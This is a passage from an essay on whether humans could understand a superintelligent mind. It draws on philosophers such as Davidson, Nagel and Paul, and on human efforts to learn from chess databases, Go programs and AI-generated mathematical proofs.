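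Davidson asked what "true" could mean for sentences like that. He drew on the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, which relies on statements such as "The German sentence 'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white." The last three words translate the German sentence. Davidson reasoned that if every such statement contains a translation, then nobody understands truth in a language independently of translation, and "true but untranslatable" has no clear meaning. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he concluded that people could never have good grounds for thinking that someone else's ideas were completely unlike their own. For instance, if people could translate none of the sounds some visitors made, they would have little reason to call those sounds a language.

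In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected that this makes the contents of the universe depend on what humans can think. He asked readers to consider people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. These people could never grasp some truths that other adults know. Similarly, there might be beings as far above us as we are above these people, who know truths that we could never grasp. Nagel also imagined one of these people wondering whether there are things that none of them could ever find out. The answer would be yes, but an argument like Davidson's would lead the person to dismiss the question as meaningless.

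Nagel's example is stronger than the usual comparisons with animals. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books, for instance, gives the example of a dog that cannot understand calculus. Nagel's nine-year-olds can talk, read and ask questions, so their limits cannot come from a lack of language. His example therefore counts against the view that a mind with language can understand everything.

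However, Edward (2009) points out in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel explains only why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us. He never examines Davidson's reason for departing from that view, the argument from Tarski. Edward offers an example that avoids the dispute. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are, but cannot understand the explanation and, because of some limit of the child's mind, never will.

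The child has every concept the explanation uses, and none of its words need translating. Edward concludes that Davidson could accept that every truth can be translated into English and still allow that humans would fail to understand some of the translations. If so, Davidson's argument leaves open the possibility that humans would understand a superintelligence as poorly as chimpanzees understand humans, even if it wrote in perfect English.

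The child is still much better off than a chimpanzee. If the losing player has three legal replies at each of the three turns before the final move, the game could go 3³ = 27 ways. A child who can recognise checkmate could play out all 27 with a teacher and confirm that every one ends in mate. The child would then know that the claim was true, though perhaps without seeing how the winning pieces work together.

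### Representing a thing and grasping it

Boudry and colleagues accuse McGinn and Chomsky of confusing "representational access", the ability to develop an accurate theory of some part of the world, with "imaginative access", an intuitive grasp of that theory. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but anyone can work out how many corners and edges it has. Moving a cube in a new direction produces a tesseract, just as moving a square out of its plane produces a cube. The cube's 8 corners appear at both the start and the end of the move, which makes 16. Its 12 edges also appear twice, and each of the 8 corners traces a new edge as it moves, which makes 32.

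Quantum mechanics is a more serious test because it describes the actual world. The Scientific American article argues that most physicists cannot really understand it and accept it because its predictions are so accurate. Boudry and colleagues agree that it is very far from everyday intuition, but they describe how physicists gradually acquire new intuitions. Beginners have to trust the mathematics even for trivial results. Experts often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate it, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. They develop these intuitions partly through comparisons with familiar things such as water waves, and one comparison can build on another. Newton explained the planets' orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and physicists later used the orbits to explain the atom.

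Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that any limit would make progress slower and harder but would never force it to stop. They also think that philosophers like McGinn have considered only the unaided brain of a single person. People use instruments to detect ultraviolet light, which they cannot see, and computers to model the climate, which no scientist could do mentally. They argue that anyone who claims a mystery is permanent should show that no possible combination of tools, metaphors and collaborators would bring people closer to solving it.

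Nobody could meet that demand, since nobody can list the tools that people may invent. It is also impossible to show that some combination of tools will work for every mystery, so the demand is little help in judging how likely closure is. The history of physics is better evidence, because it shows that people with Stone Age brains can form concepts for which evolution never prepared them. But it includes only theories that humans discovered, so any theory that people were unable to form would be missing.

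People might be unable to keep up with a superintelligence even if they could understand any one of its theories. If each new theory took a career to absorb and the machine produced a thousand a year, people would fall further behind.

### Evidence of a concept that nobody has

Nobody can give an example of a concept that humans cannot form, because they would have to form it first. But humans might still have evidence that such concepts exist. For example, a woman blind from birth could test whether other people have a sense that she lacks. She shuffles a pack of cards with raised markings, draws one and holds it up, and a friend across the room names it. She checks the answer by touch, returns the card and shuffles again. A friend who was guessing would name ten cards in a row correctly about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. After ten correct answers, she can be certain that her friend has the ability,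 even though she doesn't know what seeing is like.

Wolpert similarly suggests that people might learn something about what they cannot conceive through contact with an alien intelligence, or by building a computer that could investigate what its makers cannot comprehend. If such a machine kept solving problems that no one had been able to solve, people would know that it had something they lacked, but not whether this was a concept they could never form, one they had not yet learned, or just a faster way of searching for answers.

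Teaching would help to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers learned how hard zero was for the chimpanzee Ai because they already had the concept and spent years trying to teach it to her. A superintelligence could try to teach people in the same way. If able and willing students failed for years to learn a concept, but learned other difficult subjects from the same machine, closure would become a plausible explanation. Unlike Ai, the students could understand being told that they had failed, and they could see which of their answers were wrong.

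Without a superior teacher, people have to rely on signs that a concept is beyond them, such as their own bafflement. McGinn concedes that the long failure to explain consciousness is suggestive but not conclusive. Bafflement is weak evidence, because people were once baffled by the ideas that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill, and that solid objects are mostly empty space. Boudry and colleagues add that to be sure humans will never understand consciousness, McGinn would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works, and why the two do not fit, which is more than his own theory allows him to know.

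People cannot survey the limits of human thought from outside, because they have no method beyond all human methods. They can prove that a narrower set of methods will not solve a problem. For example, mathematicians have proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, but the proof uses algebra, which goes beyond what those two tools can do.

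### What it is like to be a bat

People can identify a different kind of gap quite precisely. In a 1974 paper, Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Many bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes. People can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouths. But they learn only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does, whereas Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

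In one of his Tanner Lectures, he connected the problem to the way physics works. Physicists describe the world in terms that any rational being could share, whatever its senses, by leaving out how things appear to particular creatures. The appearances still exist, so the physical description is incomplete. A zoologist may know how far away a bat can detect a moth, and predict which way the bat will turn, without knowing what the echo is like for the bat.

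McGinn thinks this gap also limits science. He argues that a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would have to mention those experiences, so anyone who understood the theory would understand what they are like. Humans cannot conceive of a bat's experiences, so he concludes that they could not understand the theory. This inference is doubtful, because a theory might specify which echoes seem alike to the bat, which seem louder and which are unpleasant, and link each of these facts to the bat's brain, without enabling anyone to imagine the experience. A person born blind can learn a great deal about colour vision in this way. McGinn could reply that such a theory would leave out what he wants explained, but then his argument concerns the missing experience and gives no further reason to expect trouble in other sciences.

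The bat example fits the chimpanzee analogy poorly, because bats are less intelligent than people. Humans cannot imagine a bat's experience because its senses differ from theirs, and greater intelligence does not seem to help. Humans also cannot form a realistic idea of what it is like to be a chimpanzee, despite being far more intelligent. So if a superintelligence has experiences, humans may be unable to imagine them, but it might be just as unable to imagine human experiences.

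Bostrom says that people may lack a realistic idea of posthuman life, which could include several kinds of unfamiliar experience. Some would come from new senses, such as sonar or infrared vision, and others from new faculties comparable to the appreciation of music or a sense of humour. Living much longer might be enough to produce more. He thinks that Beethoven and Goethe, if they were still alive, might have turned into rigid old grumps or reached a maturity that we can barely imagine.

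Only some of these experiences would be out of reach because humans lack brainpower. A listener who can follow only one melody at a time hears every note of a four-part fugue but misses the experience of hearing the parts answer each other. A mind that could follow four hundred parts might enjoy music that would sound like noise to any human. In such a case, greater mental capacity makes new experiences possible, and the comparison with chimpanzees is fair.

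In the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, Bostrom granted that humans might be unable to imagine the extreme bliss of beings who had rearranged the universe to maximise pleasure. But he said humans could still usefully predict much of how posthumans would think and act.

### Experiences that change the person who has them

People face smaller versions of this gap in their own lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it gives people knowledge they could get in no other way and also changes the standards by which they judge the experience. Becoming a parent often does both, because people discover what it is like to love their own child and begin to care about different things. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit usually does only the first. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) applies Paul's work to human enhancement.

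Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore does not know how parenthood will feel or what they will want once they are a parent. They can partly make up for this by asking parents, who had similar minds and similar doubts before their children were born. Nobody can ask about posthuman life in the same way, because no one has lived it yet.

Philosophers cannot agree on whether people who did not age would be bored, frightened or content, even though such people would have ordinary human brains. This shows how unreliable imagination is even when only the lifespan changes. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an immortal life would end in unbearable boredom. Martha Nussbaum suggested that this might reflect Williams's own temperament, and Richard Momeyer replied that appetites for food and sex renew themselves and that the world is too varied to exhaust. Nicholas Agar and Aubrey de Grey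 predicted that people who did not age would become terrified of accidental death. Blackford doubts this and notes that de Grey admits to a fear of driving.

Minds that copy and merge, as Vinge imagined them, would be stranger. Suppose such a mind copies itself on Monday. One copy spends the week negotiating a contract while the other looks after a sick friend, and on Friday they merge into a mind that remembers both weeks. People can work out a good deal of what would follow. For example, if the copies made conflicting promises, the merged mind would have to break one. Each week, taken alone, might even have felt like an ordinary human week, but people can hardly imagine remembering two Wednesday afternoons that are equally their own.

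Vinge thought that such possibilities strained the idea of a lasting self. He imagined distributed computer systems, in which processes constantly start, change and stop, growing until some single processes had the power of a human mind or more. He found it hard to describe this as "us" moving on to better things, and compared it to an embryo growing into a child. The child in some sense includes the embryo, but it would be odd to call the child an enhanced embryo. The comparison helps illustrate the size of the change, but it is less useful on the question of understanding, because an embryo has no thoughts about childhood, while people can already say which of their ideas about the self would no longer apply.

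### Judging a change by standards it would alter

Anyone who became such a mind would also judge the result differently. Blackford points out that a person could choose radical enhancement for bad reasons, get a life that their earlier self would have hated, and still be glad because their values had changed. If a procedure left everyone who had it pleased, whether or not it improved their lives, their satisfaction would be no evidence that it had improved them.

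Present standards are not neutral either. Blackford suggests that if earlier generations had predicted the future better, they might have prevented changes that many people now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos. He also observes that people's current values usually include some openness to new ones. For example, children want to grow up even if they sense that adults care about different things.

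Blackford borrows a distinction between aspiration and adventure from the philosopher Agnes Callard. A medical student aspires to a role that she has seen others fill. A young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure, with no particular result in mind. Radical enhancement would at first be a risky adventure. Blackford calls it "doubly unknown", because it would change people's values and nobody has been through it.

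Bostrom responds to the worry that posthuman values would be alien to us by drawing on a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. Under this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman pleasures or ideals could therefore already be human values, even if no human can yet appreciate them. Similarly, a string quartet might already be a value for an adult who has never heard music and can't yet appreciate it.

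A person may have to become posthuman to be perfectly acquainted with a posthuman life. If the transformation only gave them new information, their judgement of that life afterwards would show what they had valued all along. But if it also replaced some of their basic desires, the judgement would be that of someone with different values. Lewis's test cannot distinguish these cases unless somebody can say which changes count as learning and which as replacement, and the person who knows the new life best is the one whose judgement is in doubt.

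Blackford would prefer people to start with moderate enhancements and reconsider after each step. Those who went first could describe their new life to people who still shared most of their standards, which would fill part of the gap Paul describes. But over a long series of small changes, people could welcome each one after making the last and still end up with a life that the first of them would have refused.

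## How well people understand machines that already outperform them

Computers have been better than any human at chess since about the turn of the century and at Go since 2016. In 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. None of these machines is a superintelligence, but they allow a partial test of premise 4, the claim that a large enough gap in intelligence prevents understanding.

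A person may be able to check a result without understanding how it was found, or understand the method without being able to come up with it. For example, anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying. One way to find these factors is to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Many people who find this explanation easy would never have thought of the method themselves.

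### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame database lists every possible chess position with a given set of pieces, together with the best moves and the result they lead to. A program builds it backwards. First it marks every checkmate. Then it marks the positions from which the attacker can reach a checkmate in one move, then those in which every legal move by the defender leads to a marked position, and so on until it finds nothing more to mark. The attacker can force a win from every marked position and from no other. The program needs no strategy to do this, and the finished table doesn't explain why the best moves are best.

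In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a leading American grandmaster, tried to win a chess ending with a queen against a rook. His opponent, the computer scientist Ken Thompson, used a database to defend. Textbooks treated the ending as a routine win for the queen. Browne started from a position that can be won in 31 moves with perfect play, but he failed to win within the 50 that the rules allow. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, 19 moves more than the database needed.

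The ending of two bishops against a knight was harder. Players had long thought that the defender could often hold a draw, and relied on a fortress near the corner that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published in 1851. In 1983 Thompson's database showed that the bishops generally win, although the longest wins take 66 moves. John Roycroft, a British endgame expert, then tried to master the ending in a project with the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie, who wanted to know how much a person could learn from a source that gives only correct answers, without explanations. Roycroft could consult the database as much as he liked, and he learned a good deal, but even after long study he did not master the ending.

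Later databases produced even stranger play. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, commenting on a win that takes 243 moves, thought a grandmaster would play such an ending no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. But the grandmaster John Nunn spent years working with Thompson's databases and wrote several books that turned parts of them into principles players could use. People seem to have been able to learn more from some endings than from others.

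Roycroft's failure is the nearest thing in chess to what the chimpanzee analogy predicts, but a gap in intelligence cannot have caused it, because the database is only a very long list of answers and contains no better concepts than his. The ending may have no explanation much shorter than that list, in which case a superintelligence could not explain it either. Or it may have regularities that a better mind would notice. Roycroft's experience cannot settle which is true, because he had the answers but nobody to explain them.

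### Move 37 and what Go players learned

AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, did have something like judgement. It learned from human games and then from playing against itself. In March 2016 it played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals avoid this move because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth line, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play there about once in 10,000 times. It won that game, and the match by four games to one.

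The move was unpredictable, but people could understand it. Professionals soon explained that the stone gained influence over the centre and worked well with others far away on the board. In the fourth game Lee found a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, and he won. The one-in-10,000 figure measures how unusual a move is, which may have little to do with how hard it is to understand.

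Commentators can invent a reason for almost any winning move, so a better test of understanding is whether people's own play improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the program would have chosen. If the human's move left a 48 per cent chance and the program's 51 per cent, the human had given up three percentage points. Players gave up noticeably less after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

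Some of this improvement may come from memorisation, since a professional can learn the openings a program plays most often. But memorised moves no longer apply once an opponent does something unexpected. An earlier study by Shin and two colleagues suggested that the main improvement came only when players could run such programs themselves and look at their estimates and planned continuations, and that seeing AlphaGo's moves had helped much less. If so, players needed something closer to an explanation than Roycroft had.

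People have also learned to beat these programs with a strategy that a machine discovered. Researchers trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the best Go programs. It found that KataGo often fails to respond when an opponent slowly surrounds a large ring-shaped group of its stones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied this strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games. Pelrine could not have beaten KataGo with ordinary play, but he understood this part of its play better than the program did.

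### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the most deliberate attempt to teach people a machine's ideas. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, which it uses to estimate who is ahead and choose what to play.

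The researchers looked for a pattern in the numbers that separated positions on the line of play AlphaZero chose from positions on worse lines it had considered. If, say, the fifth and ninth numbers were consistently higher along the chosen lines, that combination would be a candidate concept. Nobody had to know at this point what it meant in chess terms.

The researchers then put the candidate concepts through two tests, and most failed. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training a weaker version of the network on examples of it and checking whether this version then chose AlphaZero's moves in new examples. They also tested whether the concept was new by checking whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

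Four of the world's top grandmasters took part in the last stage. They first tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions with no explanation in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better than at the start, with gains ranging from a few percentage points to around forty.

This is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from warming up. The teaching test matters more for premise 4 because it removed most of the candidate concepts before any human saw them. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts but provides almost no evidence about the rest. Many of those may have been noise, but some may have been real patterns that a weaker network could not learn from examples.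 Someone who believes the chimpanzee analogy would want to test those patterns on people.

### Who understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros, apart from some whose positions are simple and well known, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. It implies that the number of primes stays very close to a smooth estimate. For the primes below a trillion, of which there are about 37.6 billion, the estimate would be off by at most 1.1 million. Mathematicians therefore understood very well what the hypothesis meant, but did not know how to prove it.

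On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published it only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts its length at 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written.

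Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Several checking programs, some written by outside contributors in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The people involved had to understand what the theorem states and trust the checkers, but they did not need to know how the argument works.

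Someone who read one line of the proof every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to finish, and might still not understand the overall plan. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand such a document. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said that for the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

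Alpöge understands more than anyone else about where the proof came from, but he acknowledged announcing it before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. He chose the general direction, and Claude outpaced him towards the end. He has outlined the strategy, which derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in which finite number systems replace the whole numbers.

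Stepanov relied on the school-algebra fact that a polynomial of degree 100 cannot be zero at more than 100 points. If it is zero twice over at each of them, as (*x* − 3)² is at 3, it cannot be zero at more than 50. So to show that an equation has few solutions, it is enough to build a polynomial of fairly low degree that is zero many times over at every solution. Mathematicians recognise repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In the new proof, a long chain of operations called theta lifts takes the place of differentiation, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

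A number theorist can already learn something from an outline like this, though it is very far from the whole argument. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expected distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

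### Too long, badly written or too deep?

An argument can be hard to follow because it is very long, because its author explained it badly, or because it uses ideas the reader cannot form. Only the last would put mathematicians in the position of the chimpanzee Ai with the number zero.

So far, length and bad writing explain most of the difficulty with the Riemann proof. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted this was a joke, said the real length was about 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary. Even 60,000 pages is far shorter than the trillion-step argument imagined earlier, and mathematicians have some experience with proofs on this scale. The original proof of the classification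 of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, took about a hundred people and more than 10,000 pages. Hardly anyone has read all of it, but specialists understand the parts and how they fit together.

The proof's ideas seem mostly familiar. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that on a very early look the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and other fields. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the first reactions, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls that in March Tao had expected any solution to require either new mathematics or an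 unprecedented link between fields. Zador adds that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched more deeply than any human could.

If that holds up, the proof is beyond any one person mainly because of its breadth. Few people know automorphic forms, arithmetic geometry and analytic number theory equally well, and Alpöge himself was not an expert on some of the tools. But a dozen specialists together might know enough to follow it. This judgement is provisional because people have studied the proof for only two weeks, and the 17 million lines could contain a strange idea in a part nobody has examined.

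A second document from the same day shows that readable proofs have problems too. Torres describes how the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Experts had checked Alpöge's proof, which they could not read, within a day, but had not finished checking Masullo's readable one.

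### Proofs that experts are learning to follow

Two weeks before Alpöge's AI proof, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the conjecture implies that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at yes-or-no questions about random data. According to Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), this matters because most dramatic quantum speed-ups depend on a rare pattern in the input, and nobody knew whether they could happen without one.

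The conjecture itself is about formulas that take a string of random bits and always give an output between 0 and 1. It says that if the output varies substantially, at least one bit must have a noticeable effect on it, and that this effect cannot shrink too fast as the formula's degree rises. In the simplest case, degree 1, school algebra is enough to see why. The formula is

*p* = *c* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ,

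where each *x* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Flipping one bit changes the output by the size of its coefficient *a*. Because the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1, the sizes of all the coefficients add up to at most 1. The variance of the output is a quarter of the sum of their squares, so

variance ≤ ¼ × (largest coefficient) × (sum of coefficients) ≤ ¼ × (largest coefficient),

counting every coefficient as positive. If the variance is 0.1, flipping some single bit must change the output by at least 0.4.

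Someone who has followed this argument, rather than only checked it, can explain, for example, what would go wrong if the output could take any value. A huge number of bits with tiny effects could then add up to a large variance. A Lean certificate confirms that a theorem is true but does not enable anyone to answer such questions.

About 17 years later, a machine extended the result to every degree, which no human had managed to do, reaching a proof on the third day of its run. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), independent review was still under way two days after the announcement, but four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were already studying the proof and preparing a shorter account for other mathematicians.

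Experts have already got further in understanding some other AI proofs. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, saying only that the zeros lie within some fixed distance of the line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked its proof, unlike those of other recent AI results. Three weeks after Anthropic's Claude announced a result on the proportion of zeros that lie on the line, Youness Lamzouri presented it to a general mathematical audience in a Bonn talk titled *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*.

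Human co-authors seem to make AI-assisted results much easier to understand. In September, Tao (2026) praised a result on fluid equations that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had obtained with significant help from AI. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone, which Tao called a refreshing change from communicating through AI. In November, Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which its authors had written for human readers. A proof about the related Navier-Stokes equations came second because its general strategy was clear but the paper still needed work, and the Riemann proof came last.

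OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years. In texts that Aaronson published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she compared the paper to something written on psychedelics and called the code at its centre "some alien craziness".

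Her complaints were mostly about the writing. The paper cited irrelevant work and scattered its main claims over many pages, and she found it impossible to read without AI help. With that help, she could say on the first evening that the proof relied on a new error-correcting code with a recursive construction. She could also say how the code differed from those people had tried, and which more natural code might also work. The proof looked alien to her, but she was learning how it worked, whereas a chimpanzee could not learn physics from a textbook.

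Alpöge's release had no paper, but when a machine-checked proof does come with one, the paper can also mislead readers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in a paper that Torres summarises, found that the Lean code accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result did not match the written argument. A reader could therefore follow the written argument and still not know why the checked proof works.

### When papers outrun their authors

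At least one leading conference in theoretical computer science now requires researchers who publish machine-made proofs to show that they understand them. The organisers of STOC 2027 explain in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that they adopted experimental rules because they think AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

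The video tests whether an author understands the proof, which a Lean certificate cannot do. An author who has only checked a proof will struggle to say which step is the hard one, or why an obvious shortcut fails. The test is imperfect, because a person can rehearse a script that an AI wrote. The organisers need it because people can now submit correct papers they don't understand, which was uncommon until recently.

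In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The Riemann proof does not yet meet that standard. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Whatever people call the 17 million lines, they now know that the hypothesis is true. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted to know more than that, and had hoped the search for a proof would teach them things along the way.

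Tao (2026) gave a practical version of the same worry early in September, before anyone had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. He noted that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well their models work. He valued the problem mainly as a source of new ideas, and worried that a solution that came mostly from AI might spoil it for that purpose. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof for it. His proposal assumes that people can digest what machines produce, which seems reasonable for the proofs of 2026, although the work is slow.

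### From a small gap to a larger one

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The proof was a similar shock, but Move 37 was a single stone in a game of Go, and experts could soon explain its purpose. If people needed minutes to understand one machine's best idea and will need years to understand another's, a still better machine might have ideas they could never understand.

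The cases so far count against the simplest version of premise 4. Machines have outperformed people by wide margins, yet people with time and help have still been able to check many of the results and follow a good part of them. Being outperformed does not by itself put a mind in the chimpanzee's position. The clearest failure to understand, Roycroft's, involved a list with no intelligence at all, which suggests that understanding depends at least as much on the subject as on the size of the gap in ability.

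However, how well people understand these machines may not predict how well they would understand a much more capable one. In chess, Go and formal mathematics, people wrote the rules, and anyone can check whether a move is legal or a proof is valid. Few questions in politics or medicine are like this. If a machine recommended a tax reform for its effects over the next thirty years, nobody could run a program to verify the advice. People who could not follow the reasoning would have to rely on the machine's past record or wait to see the effects.

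The gap may also have been small in the respect that matters most, which is background knowledge. Claude learned mathematics from human writing, so its proof uses theta lifts and other tools that specialists already know. The proof is hard to read, but its readers share 50 years of number theory with Claude. If a later system spent a month developing theories that amounted to as much as those 50 years, a proof that relied on them might take only ten pages, each clear to anyone who knew the theories. But a human reader would first have to learn them, which could take a career even if every concept was within human reach. AlphaZero is a partial exception, since it learned without human games. But it learned a game that people invented, and the researchers tested the grandmasters only on concepts that a weaker network had managed to learn.

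People also chose the problems. They could recognise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a major achievement because mathematicians have wanted one since the nineteenth century. A much more capable machine might work mostly on questions that nobody has thought to ask, and people would have to learn why a question mattered before they could try to understand the answer.

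## What can be predicted about a more intelligent mind

A beginner playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its next move, but can be nearly certain that it will win. People might likewise be able to predict what a machine's actions will lead to, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Early in his career, Vinge tried to write a story about a being with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped found, quotes Vinge's account of this and draws a narrower lesson from it than he did. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by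 making those moves. Because Deep Blue played better than its programmers, they could not always predict its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind in which people thinking about a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Suppose a beginner can guess one in three of a champion's moves. The chance of guessing 40 in a row is (1/3)⁴⁰, or about one in 10¹⁹, yet the beginner can be almost sure of losing.

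Someone can be sure of a result without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. At each turn, an onlooker estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The onlooker expects the same of both programs on any single turn, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to play badly.

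Unlike RandomBlue, Deep Blue has a reason for its choice. Suppose the onlooker gives Deep Blue a 2 per cent chance each turn of giving up its queen, because such a sacrifice is occasionally brilliant. Deep Blue will do it only when it seems to work. RandomBlue will do it 2 per cent of the time regardless, so its chance of giving up its queen within 40 moves is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent, and it will usually get nothing in return. An opponent should therefore worry when Deep Blue makes a strange move and be pleased when RandomBlue does.

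Believing that a chess player such as Deep Blue is good adds information, because nobody can work out every consequence of the rules of chess. A person who could would not need to know that Deep Blue was trying to win, because they could work out the probable result from the probabilities of its moves. In very simple games such as noughts and crosses, believing that a player is good adds nothing, because people already know the best replies.

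### What the forecaster has to know

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict any of the turns. For this he has to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there. He does not need to know the city himself, or even where the journey starts.

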